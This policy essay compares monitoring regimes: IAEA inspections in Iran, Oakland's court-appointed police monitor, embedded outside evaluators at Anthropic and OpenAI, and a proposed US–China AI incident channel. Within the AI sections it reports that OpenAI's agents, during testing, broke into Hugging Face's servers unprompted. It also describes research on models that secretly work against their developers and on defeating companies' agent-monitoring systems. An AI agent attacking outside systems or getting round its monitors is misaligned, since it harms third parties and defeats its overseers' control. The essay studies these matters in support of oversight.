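The two sides disagree about who ended the monitoring. The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of "stonewalling" and argue that inspectors could return now. Iran's ambassador to the Agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran reverses cause and effect, according to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). On 29 November Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, argued that the Agency could not demand inspections while refusing to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says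 UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). Both sides have a point. The bombing made inspections impossible at first and gave Iran a reason to fear that information about surviving sites would help its enemies find targets. But the safeguards agreement gives Iran no right to suspend inspections, and Iran let inspectors into Bushehr but kept them away from the places that mattered most.

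Talks on the underlying dispute had also stalled. Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate its enriched uranium and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*. Araghchi was willing to negotiate over the stockpile but not to send it abroad, and he thought a fair formula on enrichment was possible. He asked what use an agreement would be if it were "violated two months later". Trump complained that the Iranians break deals the day after making them.

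This is a commitment problem on both sides, and inspectors can solve only half of it. They can tell Washington whether Iran is enriching uranium, but they cannot assure Iran that the United States will keep sanctions lifted or refrain from bombing it. The Agency's favourable reports before 2018 did not protect Iran when the United States changed its mind.

### What ended first

The monitoring is hard to blame for the deadlock, because at each stage the dispute over enrichment or sanctions came first and the inspectors lost access afterwards. The United States left a working deal because it objected to the terms, and Iran then cut the inspectors' access in response to sanctions and criticism. War later stopped most of the remaining monitoring. The monitoring did not create the disagreement, though it may have helped the Europeans to wait between 2020 and 2025.

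If inspectors had been relieving the pressure to settle, their absence should have increased it. Iran and the United States have exchanged proposals since June 2025 and signed the memorandum a year later. But war and a naval blockade put far more pressure on them than the loss of inspections did, and even that has not produced a settlement. The case cannot show what would have happened if inspectors had left in peacetime.

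It is also unclear whether the temporary monitoring did better than the standing kind. The six-month freeze led to an agreement, which counts in favour of short terms, but the deal collapsed before its longer time limits could be fully tested. The safeguards agreement has outlasted everything else on paper, but in practice its inspectors depend on Iran's consent almost as much as the first peacekeepers in Sinai depended on Egypt's. Article 9 requires the Agency to secure Iran's consent to each inspector it appoints.

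Losing the inspectors has made a settlement harder because Iran and the United States are now bargaining over a stockpile whose size neither can prove to the other. The Agency believes that more than 200 kilograms of the most highly enriched uranium remain at one site, and Araghchi said in March that Iran's enriched uranium was under rubble. Until June 2025, negotiators could find the total in the Agency's quarterly reports.

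## Court-appointed monitors of American police departments

Iran could keep inspectors out because no court could force it to admit them. An American city under a *consent decree* has agreed to a settlement that is also a court order, so a judge can hold it in contempt if it breaks the terms. The city accepts a list of reforms and usually pays an independent monitor to report on its progress. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Review of the Use of Monitors in Civil Settlement Agreements* (2021), the two sides generally negotiate over who the monitor will be, and the court approves their choice. Like a company under audit, the police department has outsiders examining its records and cannot simply dismiss them.

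In the earlier cases, monitors watched disputes that were at least partly open, but here the parties have already settled. Oakland, California, and the people who sued it agreed in 2003 on what the police had to change, so a monitor could no longer make either side less willing to settle. A monitor could still delay compliance and the end of court oversight. Oakland's oversight should have lasted about five years but lasted 23, longer than any other police department's in the country.

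### The Riders and the 51 tasks

In 2000 a rookie officer reported that four colleagues, who called themselves the Riders, were abusing their power in a mostly Black part of Oakland. The charges against them included false arrest, planting evidence and assault. Two juries deadlocked on most of the charges against three of the officers, and the fourth fled, according to the Associated Press' *Judge ends federal oversight of Oakland Police Department after 23 years*.

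The civil rights lawyers Jim Chanin and John Burris sued Oakland on behalf of 119 people. The city paid nearly $11 million and agreed to 51 reforms, called tasks, in areas such as the use of force, supervision, training and the investigation of complaints. The deal is called the Negotiated Settlement Agreement, but it worked as a consent decree because the court entered it as an order. The tasks were due by 1 September 2005, according to Judge Thelton Henderson's *Order Modifying Monitoring Plan* (2015). The whole process was to last five years, with a possible two-year extension.

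The monitor scores each task on whether the department has written the required policy and whether its officers follow it, according to the City of Oakland's *Police Conduct Report and Reforms (2003)*. Some tasks have a numerical threshold. Under Task 2, the department must complete 85 per cent of its most serious misconduct investigations within 180 days, which leaves time to discipline an officer before the one-year legal limit. Other tasks require more judgement, such as deciding whether commanders reviewed a shooting properly.

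To leave oversight, the city had to reach substantial compliance with every provision and maintain it for a year, under the test set out in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Placing City of Oakland into Sustainability Period*. A department could do well on almost every task and still repeatedly fail this test. If each of 51 tasks had a 98 per cent chance of staying in compliance for a year, and the tasks were independent, the chance of all of them staying in compliance would be only about 36 per cent.

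### Nine idle years and a threat

Chanin, who opposed the city in the case, told the court in 2026 that for the first nine years Oakland and its police "did absolutely nothing, hoping we would go away", according to KTVU's *Judge ends federal oversight over Oakland PD after 23 years*. The judge had already made a milder criticism in *Order Modifying Compliance Oversight Model* (Henderson, 2014), writing that the case had lasted far longer than necessary because the city had not been consistently diligent.

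In 2012 Chanin and Burris asked Henderson to put the department into receivership, which would have taken control of it away from the city. Henderson stopped short of that but appointed a compliance director in March 2013. A year later he gave that job to the monitor, Robert Warshaw, a retired police chief whose team had started work in 2010. Warshaw could now discipline and fire police commanders as well as monitor the department.

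Yassin (2026), in *Police Oversight Figures Share Recollections of OPD's Troubling Past*, reports that Chanin regards the threat of receivership as the turning point and the only thing that seemed to work. Chanin also credits Sean Whent, who became chief in 2013. The threat and Whent's appointment came so close together that their effects are hard to separate. But monitors' reports throughout the idle years had not been enough to make the department act.

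### Release postponed

In April 2014 Whent said he could "see the finish line" and expected full compliance by the end of the year, although about two dozen tasks were still incomplete (the San Francisco Chronicle's *Oakland Leaders* (2014)). By 2016 Chanin again thought the end was near. Then it emerged that several officers had sexually exploited a teenager. KTVU's *Oakland city councilman calls for police oversight to end* (2020) reported that the department was three tasks short of full compliance in 2019 but fell out of compliance with five more in less than half a year. An internal audit had found that officers failed to report using force in more than a third of the 2018 incidents it examined, and that every unreported case involved a Black or Latino suspect.

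Judge William Orrick, who had taken over the case, started the final one-year test in June 2022. In February 2023 the mayor fired the police chief for allegedly mishandling misconduct investigations, and in April Orrick's *Order Extending Sustainability Period* (2023) extended the test. Warshaw did not find the department in compliance with all 51 tasks at the same time until May 2026, according to KTVU's *Oakland police in compliance with all 51 reforms*.

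But Warshaw's next report showed that in the first three months of 2026 the department had finished only 83 per cent of its most serious investigations on time, two percentage points below the threshold. About a year earlier, Orrick had called the department's explanations for missing the same target "a staggering number of excuses". This time the police chief, James Beere, said he would not sacrifice the quality of complex investigations to meet the timeline, and Orrick accepted the explanation. On 29 September 2026 Orrick ended the oversight and dismissed the case with prejudice, so the plaintiffs cannot bring it again.

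Chanin and Burris had proposed one more year, with Oakland's civilian Police Commission reporting to the court. At the hearing they dropped their objections, though Chanin pointed out that a score of 83 per cent meant 17 per cent of the most serious cases were late. The city argued that it had already completed its year of compliance and that a two-point shortfall was no reason to continue, according to KTVU's *Will OPD oversight last one more year?* The exit depended on a judge's view of how much the department had changed, since a strict reading of the scores would have kept it under oversight.

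### Who paid for the delay

Unlike peacekeepers, Oakland's monitor made delay more expensive, which should have given the city a reason to finish quickly. But the cost was small, and the officers who had to change their habits paid none of it themselves. KTVU estimated legal and monitoring fees at about $1 million a year, or $2.50 per resident in a city of roughly 400,000. City Councilman Noel Gallo claimed in 2020 that Oakland had spent $28 million since 2003, which would be about $4 per resident a year.

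Police chiefs also changed often. The Associated Press counts Beere as the sixteenth head of the department in 23 years. Other outlets give lower numbers, but a typical chief still could not expect to be in office when the reforms produced results.

Suppose, hypothetically, that the reforms would take the people in charge 12 units of effort, and that each further year of oversight would take 1. Leaders who plan twenty years ahead will reform, because waiting would take 20. A chief who expects to leave in two years would spend only 2 by waiting, and so leaves the work to a successor. If the judge threatens a takeover that the chief considers as bad as losing 15 units, the chief has a reason to start now.

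A sunset clause would have made things worse. If the decree ended after five years regardless of what the city did, even the far-sighted leaders would lose only 5 by waiting, so they would never spend 12 on reform. Oakland, like Morocco in Western Sahara, wanted its monitor gone, and it did nothing for nine years, long enough to outlast a five-year decree.

### A monitor paid by the year

Gallo made the charge against Warshaw in 2014, when he said that the city's consultants "have no interest in leaving Oakland". By early 2017 the city had paid one of Warshaw's firms nearly $6 million since 2010 and another of his firms $495,000 since 2014, according to East Bay Express' *Oakland City Council Questions Need for Court-Appointed Police Monitor, Delays Renewing Contracts*. A finding of full compliance would end this income, and an annual fee does not reward a monitor for reaching that finding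 sooner.

Such an incentive would do the most damage in borderline cases, where a strict monitor and a lenient one could both defend their scores. Whent described two of these in a 2012 deposition. In one, Warshaw's team had marked the department down because a board of commanders had found a shooting unjustified for the wrong reason. In the other, Warshaw wanted the department to analyse its data on traffic stops, although the judge had indicated that it only had to collect them. Anne Kirkpatrick, a later chief, complained that the list of tasks kept changing. Chanin denied that the standards had changed and said the city would be done if it put even a little of the energy it spent complaining into complying.

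His reply is convincing about the large setbacks. Warshaw did not invent the exploitation of a teenager, and the department's own audit uncovered the unreported force. *Oakland Police Department's 23-Year-Long Federal Oversight Is Over* (Barmann, 2026) describes how two rookie officers chased a car at up to 100 miles per hour without lights or sirens in 2022, and the resulting crash killed a bystander. Desley Brooks, one of Warshaw's critics on the council, complained that he had not discovered some of the scandals earlier, though a monitor looking for reasons to stay would have wanted to find them.

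Real misconduct explains why the department was not ready in 2016 or 2019, but it does not show that Warshaw's disputed scores were all fair. He eventually certified all 51 tasks, against his financial interest, but only after 16 years of work. After 2014 he also helped to direct the reforms he was grading, which would have given him some reason to be generous.

The city had little leverage over Warshaw. In early 2017 the council voted unanimously to extend his contracts by two months instead of a year, much as Egypt had shortened the mandate of the peacekeepers in Sinai. Chanin reminded the council that Warshaw was an officer of the court. Henderson had already warned, in a 2012 order quoted in the court's *Allen, et al v. City of Oakland, et al*, that he would make the city pay through the court if it delayed. This arrangement protected Warshaw from a city that might have wanted a friendlier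 monitor, but people who thought the work was taking too long could do little except persuade the judge. An AI evaluator lacks this protection if the company it evaluates can stop paying.

### What decrees achieve

Oakland's police department changed a great deal under oversight. KTVU found that payouts in lawsuits over excessive force and wrongful death had fallen sharply since 2003 and were among the lowest in the Bay Area. Burris, who has sued the department for decades, said he now felt safer driving in Oakland as a Black man. Chanin called the change "astronomical", but he was still troubled that the department disciplines Black officers at twice the rate of white ones.

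Some residents are less impressed. In CBS News' *Historic federal monitoring of Oakland Police Department nearing its end*, Freedom Marley, a West Oakland resident of 18 years, said that if officers had become less aggressive, it was because they had stopped caring. Cat Brooks of the Anti Police-Terror Project thought federal oversight had been largely ineffective, though she wanted somebody to watch the police.

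The Department of Justice, defending its own programme, cites better results from two other cities. In 2005 the Vera Institute of Justice called Pittsburgh's decree a success for local police management. A Harvard study in 2009 found that after Los Angeles accepted a decree, public satisfaction with the police rose, officers used serious force less often, and serious crime fell. The findings are encouraging, but comparing one city before and after a decree cannot show how much of the change the decree caused.

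Pittsburgh received that verdict no more than ten years after the Justice Department opened its first investigation of this kind, in 1995, whereas Oakland had only just avoided receivership ten years into its own agreement. The most resistant departments stay under oversight longest, so this difference does not prove that short decrees work better than long ones. The peacekeeping studies have a similar selection effect.

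Long decrees are common, and the Department of Justice admitted in 2021 that five-year targets had often passed without any formal assessment. Decrees can also cost far more than Oakland's. The Marshall Project's *Federal Oversight of Police Has Cost Cleveland Millions* (2022) put the cost of police oversight in Cleveland at $6 million to $11 million a year since 2015. In Chicago, the monitoring team alone received more than $26 million between 2019 and 2025, according to WTTW News.

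### Fee caps, limited terms and a five-year hearing

The 2021 review led to new rules for monitors in the Department of Justice's future decrees with state and local governments. Department officials wanted to dispel the impression that monitoring had become a "cottage industry" and to reduce any incentive to prolong it for profit. The rules addressed complaints that Oakland's leaders had made for years, but they did not apply to Oakland, whose agreement was much older and came from a private lawsuit.

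The rules call for an annual cap on a monitor's fees. This limits what the city pays each year, but the monitor still earns another fee for each additional year. The review suggests linking the cap to the city's progress and experimenting with flat fees in place of hourly billing. A single fee for the whole job would remove the reward for delay, but the monitor could then earn the same money for less work by declaring success too early.

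Monitors also serve limited terms. After two or three years, the court asks the parties and the public how the monitor has performed and decides whether to reappoint the team. This puts the monitor's job at risk while the monitoring continues, which the Security Council's renewals cannot easily do. The city gains nothing by waiting for the term to end, since a replacement would check the same reforms. But a monitor who needs the city's good opinion to be reappointed may become more lenient.

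The hearing after no more than five years only reviews the decree and does not automatically end it. The city can present evidence of its progress and ask for release from all or part of the decree. If it is not ready, the court uses the hearing to set a plan for the remaining work. The hearing would help a city that has complied but is still under a decree because the court is inattentive. It would probably have done little for Oakland in the idle years. That court already had many chances to review the case, which eventually ran to nearly 1,800 docket entries, but the city had no reason to fear the next hearing until its opponents asked for a receiver.

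The review encourages courts to release a city from each section of a decree once it has complied for long enough, a less prominent rule that might have helped Oakland more. If Oakland had needed to stay in compliance on only its last ten tasks for a year, each with the same 98 per cent chance as before, its chance of success would have been 82 per cent instead of 36. Orrick did something similar in 2022 when he reduced the number of tasks under active monitoring. However, a department may neglect whatever the monitor no longer checks.

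### Exits that have nothing to do with compliance

A decree can also fail because the government loses interest in it. Barmann, citing the New York Times, writes that the Trump administration has rejected consent-decree deals in Baltimore and Chicago, as well as calls for decrees in Louisville and Minneapolis. A change of policy in Washington is a poor substitute for a time limit because it is unrelated to how far a police department has reformed, and it gives other cities a reason to stall in the hope that the next administration will lose interest too.

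Oakland could not count on that, because its opponents were private plaintiffs whose lawyers stayed for a quarter-century. Their departure leaves the volunteer Police Commission to oversee the department. A budget proposal in May would have cut the commission's funding by nearly $1 million, about what the city had been spending each year on federal oversight. The mayor has told the judge she will address the shortage.

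## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

Oakland had already agreed to reform its police when its monitor arrived, and a court kept the monitor in place when the city lost patience. By contrast, the evaluators now moving into AI companies work there with the companies' permission, not under a court order, and nobody has settled whether those companies should slow down, whether any limits should be binding, or who should decide.

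### The dispute over slowing down

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been advancing much faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI systems are getting better at building their successors. He fears that this process, known as *recursive self-improvement*, could outpace people's ability to control the results. The second is an incident in July. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing AI agents when they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although nobody had asked them to attack it. The incident made him fear that a swarm of agents could take over much of the internet.

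He wants to gain an extra year or two for alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He does not want companies to stop training models. By "pacing" he means that companies take enough time to make their models safe and that outside evaluators confirm this. These evaluators would do more than monitors usually do, because judging how much time is enough comes close to deciding how fast a company may go.

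Many people who build AI want the government to control how fast it is developed. Jasmine Wang, then a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that she and 1,385 others had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which asks the US government to do this. The blogger Zvi quotes her guess, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, that the signatories made up 8 to 10 per cent of all employees at the leading AI companies.

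OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's call, but President Trump and Nvidia's chief, Jensen Huang, disagreed, according to The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The Trump administration has instead encouraged AI companies to police themselves. In late September, Trump and leading AI executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document that Trump calls "morally binding". Independent evaluation is one of its four safety measures, but the accord does not specify how the reviews should work, The Indian Express reports. So the president and the executives could agree to have evaluators while disagreeing about whether to slow down.

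### METR at Anthropic

METR's position used to be much weaker. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* quotes an earlier statement in which the nonprofit called its tests with Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies informal pilots and said it did not yet have formal arrangements. Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access.

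Six METR staff now have Anthropic computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). The METR staff do not have access to customer data, legally privileged material or details of the models' architecture.

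Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about its risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrow categories defined in advance, and METR can then say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed. METR had less protection in a separate assessment of Anthropic's research, which it published in November, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

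METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest tier carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit in the lowest tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. NDTV reports that Anthropic will consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after that.

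Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, rather than METR as the first embedded evaluator it named. When Anthropic announced the choice in September, the two sides were still working out what Faculty would see and how it would report. Anthropic will fund the work directly. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Faculty would not meet that standard because Anthropic already runs a joint business group with Accenture.

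### OpenAI's four pilots

On 12 September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to match Anthropic and give independent evaluators "employee-like access". The agreements OpenAI announced on 16 November are narrower. Each of four organisations will examine one part of the company's safety work.

Apollo Research, which studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, will have a team of six at OpenAI for four months. It will test four claims, including that training did not encourage such behaviour and that OpenAI could detect it in a model's reasoning. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. OpenAI acknowledges that METR had proposed something broader. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of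 models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo may talk freely only to staff OpenAI has approved in advance. It cannot publish what they tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the findings.

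OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. That may happen, since it already plans a longer assessment with Transluce in early 2027. But Zvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which was the main thing Amodei wanted evaluators to do. If Anthropic and OpenAI agreed on a limit now, METR could probably find out whether Anthropic was keeping to it. No evaluator at OpenAI has that task, so Anthropic would have to take OpenAI's word.

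### The dismissed researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. In early October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR when METR investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

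OpenAI says the three researchers broke clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the dismissals had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. It gave no further detail about the breach, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Balesni denies sharing the company's intellectual property, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

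KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reported that Balesni also feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to cut its ties with METR. OpenAI did not do so, and in November it chose METR as one of its four assessors. But the dismissals may do lasting harm to candour. Whatever OpenAI's reasons were, an employee who knows what happened to Korbak may hesitate to tell an assessor something awkward, and the rules on approved contacts are another reason to keep quiet.

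### No end date and no trigger

| Evaluator and company | Subject | Freedom to publish | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | No veto, but Anthropic can require some redactions | Ongoing |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval | One review, perhaps followed by more |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers | Two reports, with redactions | Four months |
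| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality of alignment tests | No results on models used only inside OpenAI | Six weeks, perhaps followed by eight more |

Reuters' account of METR's access, published by NDTV, mentions no end date, renewal rule or finding that would oblige Anthropic to stop work. That fits the permanent presence Amodei wants. OpenAI's pilots have end dates, but these put little pressure on the company because it can keep training models after the assessors leave.

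Open-ended access makes practical sense because an evaluator who leaves after four months will miss anything that goes wrong later. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (Apollo Research, 2026) argues that tests of finished models could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because that problem arose much earlier in development. A model can also do serious damage while a company is using it internally, long before release, and the danger depends partly on how well the company supervises it.

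A departure date for the monitors would also put pressure on the wrong party. An AI company that wants to keep moving quickly would lose little except some public trust if its monitors left, just as Morocco would lose little if its peacekeepers left. A deadline would matter more if it applied to the company's permission to train. If a law allowed a company to train more capable models only while it had an outside assessment less than six months old, the company would need the evaluators to stay, and a dispute over access would delay its own work. But evaluators who could halt a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would face enormous pressure to be lenient.

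Anthropic's own safety rules contain the nearest thing to a trigger at present, an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The nonprofit METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low. METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but described the investigation as her colleagues' work, went further and concluded that Anthropic seemed to have passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its policy.

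Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, including how it measured up to its policy, along with new safety and security measures. METR can therefore tell the public that Anthropic has probably passed one of its own warning lines, but Anthropic still decides whether it agrees and how to respond.

### The comparison with bank examiners

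Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. The comparison fits their daily work, since both kinds of monitor sit among the staff, read internal documents and try to spot dangers before they reach the public. But their powers are very different. A bank examiner works for an agency that can order the bank to change its conduct, and the bank cannot remove the examiner. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued in September that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. The terms announced a month later removed Anthropic's veto over METR's reports, but METR is still there at Anthropic's invitation.

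Banks also get more examiners. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told Global Security Mag that six people could not audit a leading AI company and would spend most of their time trying to keep up with its documents. He contrasted them with the teams of rotating examiners at large banks. His firm sells security services, so he has an interest in more auditing, but the workload supports his point, because six people have to cover training, internal use, incidents and safeguards while designing their own tests.

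Legal powers are not enough to keep examiners from becoming too close to the people they watch. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York had staff inside the largest American banks before the 2008 financial crisis. It later asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision. His 2009 report, which drew on interviews with its staff, described supervisors as too deferential to the banks. Interviews held after the crisis cannot separate the effect of long residence at a bank from the effect of the New York Fed's own caution, so they do not show how quickly examiners lose their independence.

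METR started out close to the people it evaluates. Gyges quotes its disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. He thinks the standards for financial auditors would probably force METR to step aside. Those standards suit a profession with many qualified firms. Excluding everybody with friends at an AI company might also exclude many of the people who know how to test a frontier model, though METR could at least keep staff with the closest friends at Anthropic off the team that works on Anthropic.

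Rotation is the usual remedy for such attachments, because an examiner who will soon move on has less reason to please the bank. To protect trade secrets, AI companies have discussed barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. This restriction could work against rotation, and it would keep evaluators from comparing one company's habits with another's.

Money is less of a problem for METR than it was for Oakland's monitor. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, and it evaluated one of Anthropic's recent models under an unpaid agreement. But it needs AI companies to give it access. After METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, investigated the Hugging Face attack, they disclosed that a worry about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and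 redacting the report. They stood by their findings, and nothing suggests that they hid anything important, but bank examiners do not have to worry that a harsh report will end their access.

### Whether findings change decisions

If evaluators are standing in for a decision about speed, we would expect companies and governments to point to them when they decline to set limits. Some of this is happening. Companies have pitched evaluators as a safe alternative to slowing down. The White House accord took up independent evaluation, the first step in Amodei's plan, but Trump rejected the slowdown the plan was meant to achieve. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that OpenAI linked its four assessors to the accord when it announced them. Zvi noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's more demanding promise.

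None of this proves that evaluators are the reason there are no limits. Trump would probably have opposed a slowdown anyway, and without the accord, AI companies might have moved just as fast with fewer evaluators.

The other possibility is that evaluators produce evidence that leads somebody to act. The Hugging Face investigation is the best example. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but made three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. Amodei links to METR's findings where he describes how the agents behaved, and he gives the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down. He would have known about the attack without METR, but the investigation gave him and everybody else a much better account of it.

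Governments have acted too. METR's president, Chris Painter, submitted written testimony to the US Senate on the Hugging Face attack and the wider risks from AI agents. The Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the industry. In November California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is hard to say how much outside evaluators contributed to the lawsuit, because Hugging Face and OpenAI also released information. A lawsuit can punish a company for past carelessness, but it does not settle how fast the industry should develop AI.

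Evaluators' findings can more easily influence decisions about safeguards. In March a METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat part of the system that Anthropic uses to watch its own AI agents, and found several new weaknesses. In October METR and Redwood employees reported a similar result at OpenAI. A company can fix such weaknesses without deciding how fast to move, and may even speed up once it trusts its safeguards.

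METR also challenges the companies' arguments. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* concluded that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. METR objected partly to a survey of how staff used AI, which it considered weak evidence about the overall level of risk. For the next report, Anthropic showed METR a private version and extensive other data. The criticism and the response both concerned how well Anthropic had assessed the risk, and neither required the company to change its plans.

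Apollo Research had good reason to promote embedded evaluation, but before it joined OpenAI's programme it warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that such work "may not amount to much" if its findings carry little weight in decisions about AI development. It also warned about too little access and too few resources. More staff and better access would help with those two problems, but a company could still ignore what the evaluators found.

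### Watching a company speed up

The ceasefire lines in Cyprus have not moved for half a century, whereas what METR is watching at Anthropic changes from month to month. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the nonprofit examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The estimate used Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training had not caused it.

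Anthropic was therefore speeding up while its chief executive was asking the industry to slow down. Amodei may still have been sincere. He wants a joint agreement because a company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. But his company is also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors will like a fast-improving product. Like Lowland, which could keep drilling while the hydrologists counted its wells, Anthropic loses little from a delay in reaching an agreement and may benefit from it.

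The investigation is also a strong argument for monitors, because the public would know much less about how urgent the dispute is if METR had stayed outside Anthropic. The estimate relies on models that Anthropic has not released, including three that finished training between July and October. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, explains that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old rate. He adds that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration.

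Some of the other evidence is weaker. Staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average. METR gathered this figure from informal Slack polls and interviews. It had criticised Anthropic earlier in the year for relying on a staff survey, partly because METR's own research shows that people struggle to judge such things accurately, and the same caution applies to this figure.

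Readers cannot check much of the rest. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative about risk. According to Zvi, the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, which would help show whether the acceleration is likely to continue. McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show other companies how to go faster too. His argument is plausible, and it means that an evaluator is least able to publish the facts most relevant to the dispute over speed.

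Faster progress also makes each finding go out of date sooner. METR published its verdict on the July models on 5 November, 113 days after the date it applied to. At 1.9 times the pace of a year earlier, Anthropic would have made as much progress in that time as it used to make in about 215 days. If the pace doubled again, METR would have to finish its reviews in half the time to stay equally far behind. Legislators are even slower. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

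Even if the companies agreed on a speed limit, evaluators would find it hard to enforce with today's measurements. Suppose the limit were twice the rate of progress before October 2025. METR's best estimate for Anthropic is 1.9 times that rate, just under the limit, but the confidence interval extends well below and well above it. Anthropic could claim to have complied and a rival could accuse it of cheating, both citing the same report. A limit on something easier to count, such as the computing power used in a training run, would avoid this problem. But it would not directly restrain the kind of acceleration METR found, which came mostly from AI's help with research.

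## Monitoring between states: the US–China channel and proposed AI inspectorates

METR could measure how fast Anthropic was speeding up because the company let METR's staff in. By contrast, neither the United States nor China has agreed to let the other's officials, or an international body, inspect its AI companies or data centres. The two governments have promised to warn each other about dangerous incidents and to keep talking about the risks. Researchers have designed inspection systems in some detail, but these would check compliance with limits that the governments have not agreed on.

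### From Geneva to Shenzhen

China turned the 2024 Geneva talks with the United States towards export controls on chips, but the two countries still reached one narrow agreement. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that November that humans must make the decision to use nuclear weapons.

In September 2026 the two governments made more progress by leaving chips out of their talks. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September, in talks that did not cover export controls. China's commerce ministry called the talks the first AI dialogue under the mechanism the two countries use for trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Within days,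 Trump and Xi had agreed to the channel and to another round of talks by November, before their officials had worked out the details. A week later Brown (2026), in *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*, still described the system as something Washington would propose.

Bessent said on the 10th that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices in November for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). 玉渊谭天, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, called for firmer rules in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: a shared definition of a major risk, a list of incidents that each side must report, a reporting deadline, and some consequence for a side that fails to report.

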